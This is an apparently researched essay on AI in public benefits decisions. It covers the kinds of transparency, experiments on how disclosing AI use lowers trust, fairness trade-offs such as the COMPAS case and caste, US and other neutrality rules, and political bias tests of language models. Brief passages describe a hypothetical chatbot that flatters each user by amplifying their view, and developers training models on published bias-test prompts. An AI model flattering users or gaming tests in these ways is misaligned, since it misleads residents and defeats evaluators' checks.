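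The differences in what people receive are better supported by evidence, though they don't follow cultural lines very closely. A Saudi and a European who asked about the same Saudi law would probably get equally poor answers. Two neighbours who share a language and a faith would get different service from the benefits office if one had typed payslips and the other had handwritten ones. An office would therefore learn more about whom its system fails from error rates broken down by type of document, as NIST suggests, and by the language of the application than from rates broken down by nationality alone.

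## What counts as transparency, and does it earn trust?

Transparency concerns what an organization tells other people. A benefits office could measure its error rates for every type of document without being transparent about them, if it never shared the figures. A claimant would learn something different from each of the four kinds of transparency. The best-known recent experiments study disclosure that AI is in use, but a claimant who has been refused usually has more need of the reason and of somebody to call.

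### Four kinds of transparency in one letter

Suppose a claimant earns €540 every two weeks, or €1,170 a month, well below the limit of €1,900. The system treats the €540 as a weekly wage and calculates her income as €2,340 a month, so the office refuses her claim.

If an AI system gets someone's income wrong, an explanation such as "We counted your income as €2,340 a month because your payslip shows €540 a week" would let them spot the error at once, even if they knew nothing about AI. A notice that AI was used would give them no hint of the mistake.

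The office can check whether this was the real reason by correcting the stated fact and running her file again. If the system still refuses her at €1,170 a month, the reason in the letter was wrong or incomplete.

Documentation describes the system instead of her case. It might record which data the developer trained the model on, how the vendor tested it and how often it misreads handwritten payslips. Few claimants would read it, but a lawyer at a tenants' association could use it to argue that the office should reopen every refusal that involved a handwritten payslip.

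The letter could also give the name and phone number of the manager who decides appeals. Even if the letter explained nothing, the claimant could then call and ask. This would help much less if the manager could tell her only what was already in the letter.

### Does admitting the use of AI lower trust?

People tend to trust someone less when that person admits to using AI. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports this from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a summary from the researchers' university, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. The summary also reports that investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements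 disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often, though the drop was slightly smaller among those with a favourable view of technology.

Schilke and Reimann tested a document much like a refusal letter in a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a notice from the managing director dismissing a colleague. One randomly chosen group was also shown that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw a spinning loading symbol instead. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations.

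In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw no mention of ChatGPT would trust the director more about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference. The study had so few participants that the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate, but the 13 earlier experiments make zero unlikely.

Schilke and Reimann argue that people trust the director less because using ChatGPT for such a notice seems unusual, which makes him seem less committed to his job and less authentic. The original data and a replication both fit this sequence. However, the researchers randomised only the disclosure, not the impressions that followed, so the order of the later steps rests partly on theory.

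They also asked people about an acquaintance who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Seventy-six participants had concerns, and some said she was "taking the easy route" or not looking at the candidates herself. A claimant could fairly make the same complaint about a caseworker who signs letters without reading them. If a label makes claimants correctly suspect that nobody opened their files, their loss of trust is justified.

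People in the comparison group trusted the director more, but they didn't know how he had written the notice. Schilke and Reimann measured how much people trusted him, not whether he deserved it. A drop in trust is bad for the director but may be better for his staff, which complicates the idea that disclosure "backfires".

A label can also make people's judgements less accurate. *LLM or Human* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which people rated identical texts far more favourably when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". A claimant who reacts this way may contest a correct refusal because AI drafted the letter, or accept a wrong decision if a person wrote it.

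### More detail can mean less trust and more checking

Telling readers more about how AI was used does not necessarily restore their trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) varied how much detail 40 news readers received about the use of AI in writing an article. Trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed, yet about two-thirds of the readers preferred detailed disclosures. Disclosure also made readers more likely to check the article's sources.

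These readers may have been consistent, since people can want information that lowers their trust, just as a house buyer wants a surveyor's report. A newspaper that looked only at trust would conclude that it should withhold such information, even though disclosing it gives readers a reason to check what they read. The sample is small, though, and news differs from benefits decisions, which people can't simply get from another provider.

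Explaining how a system works can also improve one attitude towards it without changing another. Orgill (2026) tested whether transparency changed students' attitudes to software that automatically grades written answers. Students who used the transparent version thought the software was more accurate, but they were no more willing to let it grade them on a test. Orgill suggests that they may already have trusted such software more than students in earlier research did, which would leave less room for transparency to increase their trust. Another possible reason is that a student who understands the software still loses just as much if it makes a mistake.

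Average trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. Suppose 20 of every 100 refusals are wrong, and 30% of refused claimants appeal, whether or not the refusal was correct. Then 6 of the 30 appeals come from people who were wrongly refused. Now suppose the office starts to explain its calculations, and 60% of the wrongly refused appeal because they can see the mistake, while only 10% of the others do. Then 12 of the 20 appeals come from people who were wrongly refused.

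A survey might find that average trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same after this change. The figures are invented, but an experiment could look for such a pattern by giving people both correct and incorrect letters. A useful explanation would raise trust in the correct letters and lower it in the incorrect ones.

### Information that people cannot judge

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill argued that openness is a weak remedy for mistrust. Publishing more information reduces secrecy, but it doesn't stop people from deceiving one another, and large amounts of unsorted information may confuse those who can't assess it. People may also write more guardedly if they expect everything they write to become public. She argued that information supports trust when its audience can check it and question the people who supplied it.

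The benefits office could publish a 90-page technical report and give the claimant no reason to trust it. She can't tell whether the vendor's test was hard, or whether 95% is good for this kind of system. But she can compare "€540 a week" with her payslip. O'Neill's argument therefore counts against relying on documentation much more than against explaining individual decisions.

One can reply that people rarely judge evidence on their own. A claimant who trusts her tenants' association can benefit from a report she never opens if somebody there reads it. Publication may also give the vendor a reason to correct an embarrassing error rate before a competitor quotes it. This is a good reply, but it only works if the claimant has access to such helpers, and if they are independent of the office and get enough detail to test the vendor's claims.

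Outsiders often don't get that detail about the general-purpose AI models that vendors build their products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and the average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training and about how people use the models after release.

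Most developers publish test results, but often with too little information about the method for outsiders to repeat the test. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the tests. If a public collection of sample payslips was in the training data, a perfect score on those payslips shows a buyer little about how the model will read new ones, much as a student can pass an exam by seeing the questions beforehand.

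The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, but the fall does not precisely measure a loss of openness. The researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. Some of the decline does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

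How much a developer discloses seems to depend more on its type of customer than on its nationality. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest about how they built their models. American companies scored higher on average than others, but the two lowest scorers were also American. A city government may therefore be able to get information by requiring it in the contract, which a claimant using a free chatbot can't do.

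A developer can let people download a model without documenting it well. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release models that anyone can download and run, but they scored 32 and 26 on the index. The index measures disclosure, not quality, so a developer could score 100 by thoroughly documenting a bad model.

### What experts in ten countries meant by transparency

O'Neill's distinction between disclosing information and enabling people to judge it also appears in interviews outside Britain. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Oguine, Oguine and colleagues interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Bangladesh, Nigeria, New Zealand, Mexico and France. They asked each expert to define five values common in AI ethics (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) "based on your cultural context".

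Oguine and colleagues conclude that the experts understood transparency as accountability that builds trust, not as technical disclosure. The experts wanted people to be able to understand decisions, question them and trace where they came from. One described farmers who became uneasy about sharing their data when they asked how an AI tool knew whether it would rain and nobody could tell them. A New Zealand expert complained that a system gives confident answers and that "the only way to know is if you already knew the answer".

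The experts also reinterpreted other values. For example, they took fairness to include whether people can get access to AI at all. Oguine and colleagues call such differences *translation gaps*, which occur when people in some place understand a global principle differently from those who wrote it. In the benefits office, managers might think they are transparent because they put a technical report online, while claimants take "transparent" to mean that somebody will answer their questions. Both groups could support a rule that requires transparency and then disagree about whether the office has followed it.

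The interviews show that such readings exist, but not how common they are. Oguine and colleagues identified 62 suitable experts and interviewed 14, and warn that these accounts don't represent the cultures concerned. Most of the experts were researchers or worked in the technology industry, so they may understand transparency differently from a farmer or a claimant. One expert from Bangladesh thought users there don't much care how a system works as long as it is convenient, which seems to conflict with the idea that they want to trace its decisions.

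The question also encouraged cultural answers. Experts asked to define transparency "based on your cultural context" were unlikely to reply that it meant the same thing everywhere. Oguine and colleagues then compared the answers with global frameworks, not with those of similar experts who saw transparency as technical disclosure. Only one participant came from Europe and only one from the United States.

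The frameworks are less technical than this contrast suggests. The EU guidelines call for explanations suited to the person, and the OECD says people should have enough information to challenge a result. O'Neill, a British philosopher, asks for much the same thing as the experts. Part of the gap may therefore be between the people who write principles or use systems and the companies that apply the principles, whatever country they are in.

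Oguine and colleagues credit a remark about how Māori people "talk about us, rather than I" to an expert they list under Bangladesh. The expert may have been describing another culture, or somebody may have mixed up the labels, since the sample included two experts from New Zealand. The same participant told the story about the farmers, so that story isn't reliable evidence of how Bangladeshis understand transparency until the labels are clear.

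### Whom the experiments leave out

Experiments could show more directly whether people in different countries respond differently to disclosure, but most of the evidence comes from a few rich countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews experiments on disclosing AI use, all with participants from the United States, the Netherlands or Britain. Disclosure lowered trust in several settings, but in advertising it sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it.

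The wider literature has a similar imbalance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. About 28% covered the United States, and no other country reached 10%. Only about 10% compared several countries. This literature therefore provides much more evidence about how Americans react to AI than about whether people elsewhere react the same way.

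If Schilke and Reimann are right that disclosure lowers trust because using AI seems unusual, the loss of trust should be smaller where everybody already uses AI, and it should fade as AI becomes ordinary. It might differ as much between two professions as between two countries, because a benefits caseworker and an advertising copywriter, for example, work under different expectations about who should do the thinking.

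Naming the company behind a system may affect people differently too. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Those with more trust in institutions felt stronger emotional trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, relative to ChatGPT than those with less. The survey measured attitudes at one time, and its participants were mostly young, so it can't show what effect a label would have. But it suggests that "built by a domestic company" could reassure some claimants and worry others.

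Researchers could test this directly by giving people in several countries different versions of the same refusal letter. One version would disclose only that AI was used, another would explain the calculation, a third would link to documentation and a fourth would name the manager. The researchers would have to check that the translations had the same meaning, especially for words such as "explain" and "responsible". They would also need to put mistakes in some letters to see which version helped people find the mistakes, as well as which version people liked.

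### What the law requires people to disclose

If disclosing the use of AI reduces trust, an office that discloses voluntarily puts itself at a disadvantage. Ober reports that trust falls even further when somebody else exposes the use of AI, but silence may still be the better bet. Suppose disclosure would reduce trust in the office by 10 points and exposure would reduce it by 25. Silence then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. A legal duty to disclose removes this advantage if somebody enforces it. Schilke and Reimann likewise think people will follow workplace disclosure rules if exposure is a credible threat.

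The EU's duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, a briefing by Luxembourg's industry federation, explains the article's two most general requirements. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.

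Stricter rules apply to content that could mislead the public. According to the law firm COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*, organisations that use AI to create deepfakes or text on matters of public interest must clearly disclose this. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes.

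The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before the obligations began. The Commission approved the content before all the translations were ready and planned to adopt the text formally once they were, according to its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). For at least a few weeks, a small office's access to the official advice could depend on which languages its staff read.

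These rules would do little for the refused claimant. She never talks to the sorting system, and a private letter about her rent isn't a deepfake and probably isn't a text on a matter of public interest. The vendor may have to put a machine-readable mark in the draft, but that won't help her when she gets the letter on paper.

China and South Korea also focus on disclosing the use of AI. China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content as well as hidden labels in the file. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and flag the content to users. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product or service relies on generative AI, or on AI that could seriously affect people's lives or rights. Companies must also label generated output.

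The three approaches would inform a person at different times. China's labels stay attached to a text or video as it spreads, which helps against fakes but matters little for a decision in a private file. Advance notice like South Korea's could help a benefits claimant more. If she knew before applying that software would read her payslip, she could type out the figures or ask for a caseworker, instead of first learning about the software from a refusal letter, when she can only appeal.

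The AI Act contains a right to an explanation, separate from its rules on labels. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide by Agent Liability EU for organisations that use AI, the right applies to people affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The guide gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main rules for such systems to December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a claimant could rely on this right today.

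Even when she can, much will depend on how courts read Article 86, which entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. An office might argue that "your income exceeds the limit" states the main element. A claimant who received only that sentence would not know that the system had doubled her wages in its calculation.

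## What makes an AI system impartial, and who decides?

A claimant can learn from an explanation that the office made a mistake in her file, but not whether it makes such mistakes more often with people like her. Finding that out requires comparing groups of claimants by some standard. That comparison concerns impartiality between persons, whereas impartiality between viewpoints concerns how a system treats opinions. Suppose the benefits office adds a chatbot to its website, and one resident asks it for the best case for raising the income limit while another asks for the best case for lowering it. The chatbot might help both equally well even if the sorting system wrongly refused immigrants far more often than citizens.

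### Three equalities that conflict

Suppose the office refuses every application that the system labels "probably ineligible" and approves the rest. The office wants to treat recent immigrants and citizens alike, but immigrants are more often ineligible because the scheme requires two years' residence. Three figures matter for each group. *Precision* is the share of refusals that are correct. The *miss rate* is the share of ineligible applications that the office approves. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of eligible applications that the office refuses.

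Equality on all three sounds like a modest promise. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect system cannot keep it when the groups differ in their share of true cases, here ineligible applications. The figures obey an identity:

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of applications that are ineligible, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision. The identity follows from counting. The number of ineligible applications and the miss rate determine the number of correct refusals. That number and the precision determine the number of wrong refusals. Dividing the wrong refusals by the number of eligible applications gives the false-alarm rate.

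| | Recent immigrants | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Ineligible** | 500 | 200 |
| **Correct refusals (miss rate 20%)** | 400 | 160 |
| **Wrong refusals (precision 80%)** | 100 | 40 |
| **Eligible** | 500 | 800 |
| **False-alarm rate** | 20% | 5% |

In this invented case, refusal letters are equally likely to be correct in both groups, but eligible immigrants are four times as likely as eligible citizens to receive one. The office could lower the share of eligible immigrants it refuses to 5% and keep the same share of its refusals correct, but it would then miss 80% of immigrants' ineligible applications. Or it could keep missing the same share of ineligible applications in both groups and refuse 20% of eligible citizens, but half of its refusals to citizens would then be wrong. More accurate software would reduce the errors, but some conflict between these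 measures would remain until every refusal was correct.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally precise for both groups. Both were right about the figures. In the data, which came from one Florida county, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. If the label had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, that gap alone would make the false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

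The identity doesn't determine which equality to give up. An eligible claimant has most reason to care about false alarms, because she could lose the flat because of one. A finance director may care more about misses, and a caseworker deciding whether to trust the system needs to know its precision. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". If the city council doesn't choose, the vendor will choose for it, perhaps just by setting a threshold that maximises overall accuracy.

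The office may also estimate the share of true cases from its own past refusals. If earlier caseworkers wrongly refused many immigrants, the estimate will be too high for immigrants. An auditor could then find the system equally precise for both groups only because it repeated those mistakes.

### Whose sense of fairness?

One way to choose a standard of fairness is to ask people what they consider fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. When participants saw no sign that the task was harder for one group, they preferred a system that was equally accurate for both. When separate systems for each group had performed differently, they tended to think it fairer for a single system serving both groups to preserve that gap.

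This suggests that people care about the cause of a difference as well as its size. Immigrants' higher refusal rate might seem fair to someone who knew about the residence rule and thought it reasonable. But Tong and colleagues recruited through a university department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, so the participants are a poor guide to public opinion. The paper's abstract and introduction also contradict each other on whether a shortage of training data made people more or less willing to accept a gap.

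*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of 39 studies, found that the data came "almost exclusively" from Western democracies. Of these studies, 23 took place in the United States, one in China and none solely in India. A council outside the West that used this evidence to choose a fairness criterion would mostly be adopting American opinion.

A sense of fairness may develop differently across cultures. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* cites an experiment with children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Children in all seven countries came to dislike getting less than a peer, but a dislike of getting *more* was more common in the West. However, how a child shares rewards with a playmate is weak evidence of what an adult would think about housing support after some reflection, and the experiment doesn't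 show which criterion people in Senegal or Canada would choose for an algorithm.

### Caste, and groups that a standard test would miss

The office must first decide which groups to compare. For the same paper, Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had long worked with marginalised communities in India. They argue that fairness research had concentrated on race and gender as Americans discuss them and hardly examined caste, a ranked social status that people inherit at birth. A vendor could pass every test for racial bias without learning how its system treats Dalits, the most oppressed group.

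Deleting caste from the application form wouldn't solve the problem, because a system can infer it from a surname, an occupation or a neighbourhood. Developers also can't just copy a list of such proxies from another country. American postcodes often indicate race because of past segregation, while many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but in a village its owner may be the richest person there.

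Some of the problems the paper describes would affect any benefits office. Members of the Hijra community, a marginalised group of transgender and intersex people, may share one home, and a system that expects households to be families could treat them as fraudulent. Records can also describe the wrong person, because women often borrow phones and male heads of household sometimes answer surveys on women's behalf. If the office used such records to compare error rates for men and women, the rates could look equal only because of these mix-ups.

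India also defines a fair result in its own way. Its constitution provides for *reservations*, quotas that set aside places for Dalits and Adivasis (Indigenous peoples) and were later extended to other disadvantaged groups. Nearly all the interviewees discussed reservations as a possible technique for algorithmic fairness. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, has banned various quotas.

The three equalities concern errors, so a quota doesn't correspond to any of them. Suppose a city has 100 flats for 300 eligible families and reserves 30 flats for Dalit families. A system could judge every family's eligibility correctly and still give Dalit families only ten flats, if it ranked families by their time on a waiting list that Dalits had only recently been able to join. All three error rates would be zero, but the system would fall 20 flats short of the quota. Defenders of the quota would say that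 the office has to repair an old injustice as well as avoid new errors, while opponents would object that some families lose a flat because of their caste.

The interviews show what a standard test can overlook. They don't show how Indians in general rank these ideas, because Sambasivan and colleagues chose interviewees for their knowledge of discrimination, and a third of them lived outside India. The interviewees' concerns also apply outside India, since an office in London or Toronto may have claimants whose surnames reveal their caste to people familiar with such names. Sambasivan and colleagues also warn that adjusting a model to local categories can be superficial if the communities concerned have no power over how the model is used. The experts Oguine and colleagues interviewed, who counted access to AI as part of fairness, had a related worry.

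### Neutrality as a legal requirement

Governments also disagree about what a system should be impartial between. In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Trump (2025) ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to be factually accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

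Some of the failures that Trump cited would count as bias on almost any definition, such as a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The definition of DEI is more contentious, because it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many researchers think these can be studied, and a neutral system would presumably explain both the evidence for them and the criticisms. Trump named no dogma from the opposite side. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice.

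The later rules are less explicit about DEI. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates the neutrality principle for agencies without mentioning DEI. It directs them to put both principles into new contracts and to collect basic documentation from vendors. Agencies that want more assurance can ask for bias test results and for details of any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations.

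The General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency, then worked on a standard contract clause. The March 2026 draft named DEI, which the June draft left out (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). But the June draft was stricter in requiring contractors to "ensure" neutrality, not just make commercial efforts towards it. It also allowed the government to test their systems without notice, using undisclosed benchmarks. In October, GSA issued a version for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance on the two principles later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

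China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer has to favour an official outlook instead of staying neutral between several. EU law is mainly concerned with impartiality between people. It prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin and religion, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include checks for bias. But EU law has no general requirement that chatbots be neutral between political opinions.

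These rules can place conflicting demands on a developer. Suppose a company adjusts an image generator so that it doesn't show every surgeon as a man. The company may see this as correcting a bias against women. Trump's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", so an American official could see the same adjustment as ideology. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on whether the standard is the share of surgeons who are women today, an even split, or the proportion in the training data. Each standard has defenders, and requiring a system to be "neutral" doesn't specify which one to use.

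Enforcing impartiality is also difficult. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, notes that US agencies already use language models to deliver benefits. She objects that Vought's instructions let vendors assess their own neutrality and require agencies to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". She also argues that the government kept expanding its use of xAI's Grok despite evidence that the model had produced conspiratorial and inflammatory content. If she is right, the government has itself failed to be impartial by applying its standard unevenly.

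### Does political slant follow the developer or the language?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was. American models answering in English gave more favourable descriptions of Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those that Chinese models gave in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Those models are now out of date, but *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide when it compared nine models on 24 issues. DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, and the other models mostly took the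 opposite side.

A larger experiment suggests that the developer matters much less. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, gender and healthcare. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the passages for and against apart, then used its scores to place each model's "neutral" writing between that model's own two extremes.

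This neutral point changed with the language of the prompt. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic differences and the choice of model for 12%. But systematic differences made up only 12% of all the variation, so language explained about 7% of the total and the model about 1.5%. The remaining 88% was variation among passages from the same model in the same language on the same topic, mostly because of how the request was worded. A resident might therefore change the slant of the answer more by rephrasing her question than by switching from English to Turkish.

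No language produced answers that leaned consistently in one political direction. Answers in two languages could be far apart on democracy but match, or reverse their relative positions, on another topic. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the pattern matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance. This is evidence against the idea that a model answering in Thai simply reflects the opinions of Thai people.

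Translation may explain part of the effect, since the researchers had only one translation of each phrase. Replacing a word with a synonym in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.16 units on their scale, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Other studies disagree about how much language matters. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the most left-libertarian answers in English and more centrist or right-leaning ones in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. But *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that translating questions about rival countries into Russian, French and Chinese made only a marginal difference.

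The DeepSeek finding and the *Clash of Languages* result are compatible because the two methods detect different things. Amayuelas and colleagues measured each model against its own account of both sides. If a developer had trained a model to praise the government even when arguing against its policies, both of the model's extremes would shift together, and its neutral point could still fall between them. They also didn't test topics involving a particular government or territorial dispute. The choice of developer may therefore matter a great deal for a question about Hong Kong, even if it matters little for an essay on public transport.

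Telling a model which country the user comes from does not reliably make its answers favour that country. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested this with questions about international conflicts. Depending on the model, 12% to 33% of answers shifted towards the user's stated country and 7% to 23% shifted away from it. The net shift was statistically significant for only one model, Qwen3.5-397B.

### What the companies test

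OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, and they define bias differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with each topic worded five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model checked answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did.

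Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared each model's answers to pairs of opposing requests, such as arguing for a Democratic healthcare policy and then for a Republican one. A model scored well if both answers were equally helpful. Across 1,350 pairs, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. All of these models now have successors, so the methods will stay relevant longer than the ranking.

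A chatbot that flatters its users could do well on Anthropic's main measure and badly on OpenAI's. If the office's chatbot enthusiastically told one resident that the income limit was a scandal and told his neighbour that claimants were bleeding the city dry, it would have treated them symmetrically, but OpenAI would mark it down both times for amplifying the user's view. A chatbot that answered every political question with the same bland paragraph might avoid most of the faults OpenAI looks for, but it wouldn't help anyone make a case.

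Each company used one of its own models as the main grader. Anthropic checked its results with other graders, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the answers it compared for even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right, since they may share a slant. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a difference of principle between the graders, with GPT-5 sometimes passing a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This affected Llama 4's score most.

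Both tests also concentrated on American politics. OpenAI began with American English and says that early results show the same main kinds of bias in other regions. The kinds of bias may be the same, but *Clash of Languages* gives reason to doubt that a score in English holds for other languages. Amayuelas and colleagues used a version of Anthropic's method in 16 languages and found that 14.5% of pairs were uneven. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. In uneven pairs, the models favored the side arguing for a policy 11.5 times as often as the side arguing against it. Two alternative graders found fewer uneven pairs, but the topics and direction were the same.

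### Can a test be neutral about neutrality?

To test whether an AI system is neutral, someone has to choose the topics, the sides to include and a rule for what counts as equal treatment. Suppose the income limit for housing support is €1,900, one party wants to raise it to €2,100 and another wants to lower it to €1,700. A tester who balances those two positions leaves out a small party that wants to abolish the support and another that wants to give it to everyone. If the party that favours abolition wins a third of the seats at the next election, the political middle will move, and a chatbot that was neutral before the election could look biased afterwards without any change to its software.

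Equal treatment also conflicts with accuracy on some questions. Whether the limit *should* rise depends on values as well as facts, but whether the last rise reduced evictions is a factual question. If the evidence clearly supports one answer, giving two equally confident answers would mislead one of the residents. The US rules require both truth and neutrality, which works only if people agree about which questions are still open, and often they don't.

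Andrew Hall and two co-authors let users judge neutrality instead of defining it themselves. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral to users, who also trusted those answers more. This method is useful to a company that wants customers across the political spectrum. But it measures perceptions, and people who share a prejudice will see an answer with that prejudice as neutral. It would also give different results in Texas and in Denmark, so it is better for adapting a chatbot to a place than for judging whether the chatbot is impartial.

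Buyl and colleagues doubt that neutrality is achievable. They cite philosophers who consider the notion ill-defined, including Chantal Mouffe, who would rather have openly competing viewpoints than a supposedly neutral one. On this view, a choice between chatbots with declared outlooks might serve residents better than one chatbot that claims to have none. That seems reasonable for newspapers, and perhaps for general chatbots, since people can consult several. This approach works poorly for a benefits office, because claimants can't switch to another office if they dislike its politics.

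Testing can still help, because people who disagree about where the political centre lies can recognise some failures, such as a chatbot giving one resident three careful paragraphs and his neighbour a few bullet points. Testing for such failures requires less agreement than trying to locate the centre. It would still miss plenty of slant, particularly in which topics a chatbot raises and which facts it leaves out.

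Openness about the test also helps. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic in Delhi can see that most of the prompts concern American disputes and write different ones. But a developer can also train its models on published prompts, which gives GSA a reason to keep its benchmarks secret. If they stay secret, nobody outside the government can object that they treat one party's opinions as neutral. An agency could reduce both problems by publishing its definition of neutrality, its list of topics and some sample questions, and keeping the remaining questions secret until after the test.

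## Who is expected to answer when an AI system causes harm?

Even a well-tested system will wrongly refuse some people, and they need someone who must answer for the mistake. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

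The system read the claimant's fortnightly wage of €540 as weekly pay, and the office refused her claim. If she appeals to a tribunal, the office is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The office must produce and defend its calculation. The tribunal can ask why the caseworker signed the letter without noticing the dates on the payslip, rule that the refusal was wrong, and order the office to pay her for the missing months.

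Much of what an office might call accountability doesn't meet this definition. A published table of error rates gives a forum useful information, but nobody has to answer questions about it. Staff on a complaints line who just thank callers for their feedback don't judge what the office did. A manager who explains refusals only out of kindness has no obligation to do so, and her successor can stop. Consulting claimants before buying the system, as Mhlambi recommends, doesn't count either, because the office hasn't yet done anything to answer for.

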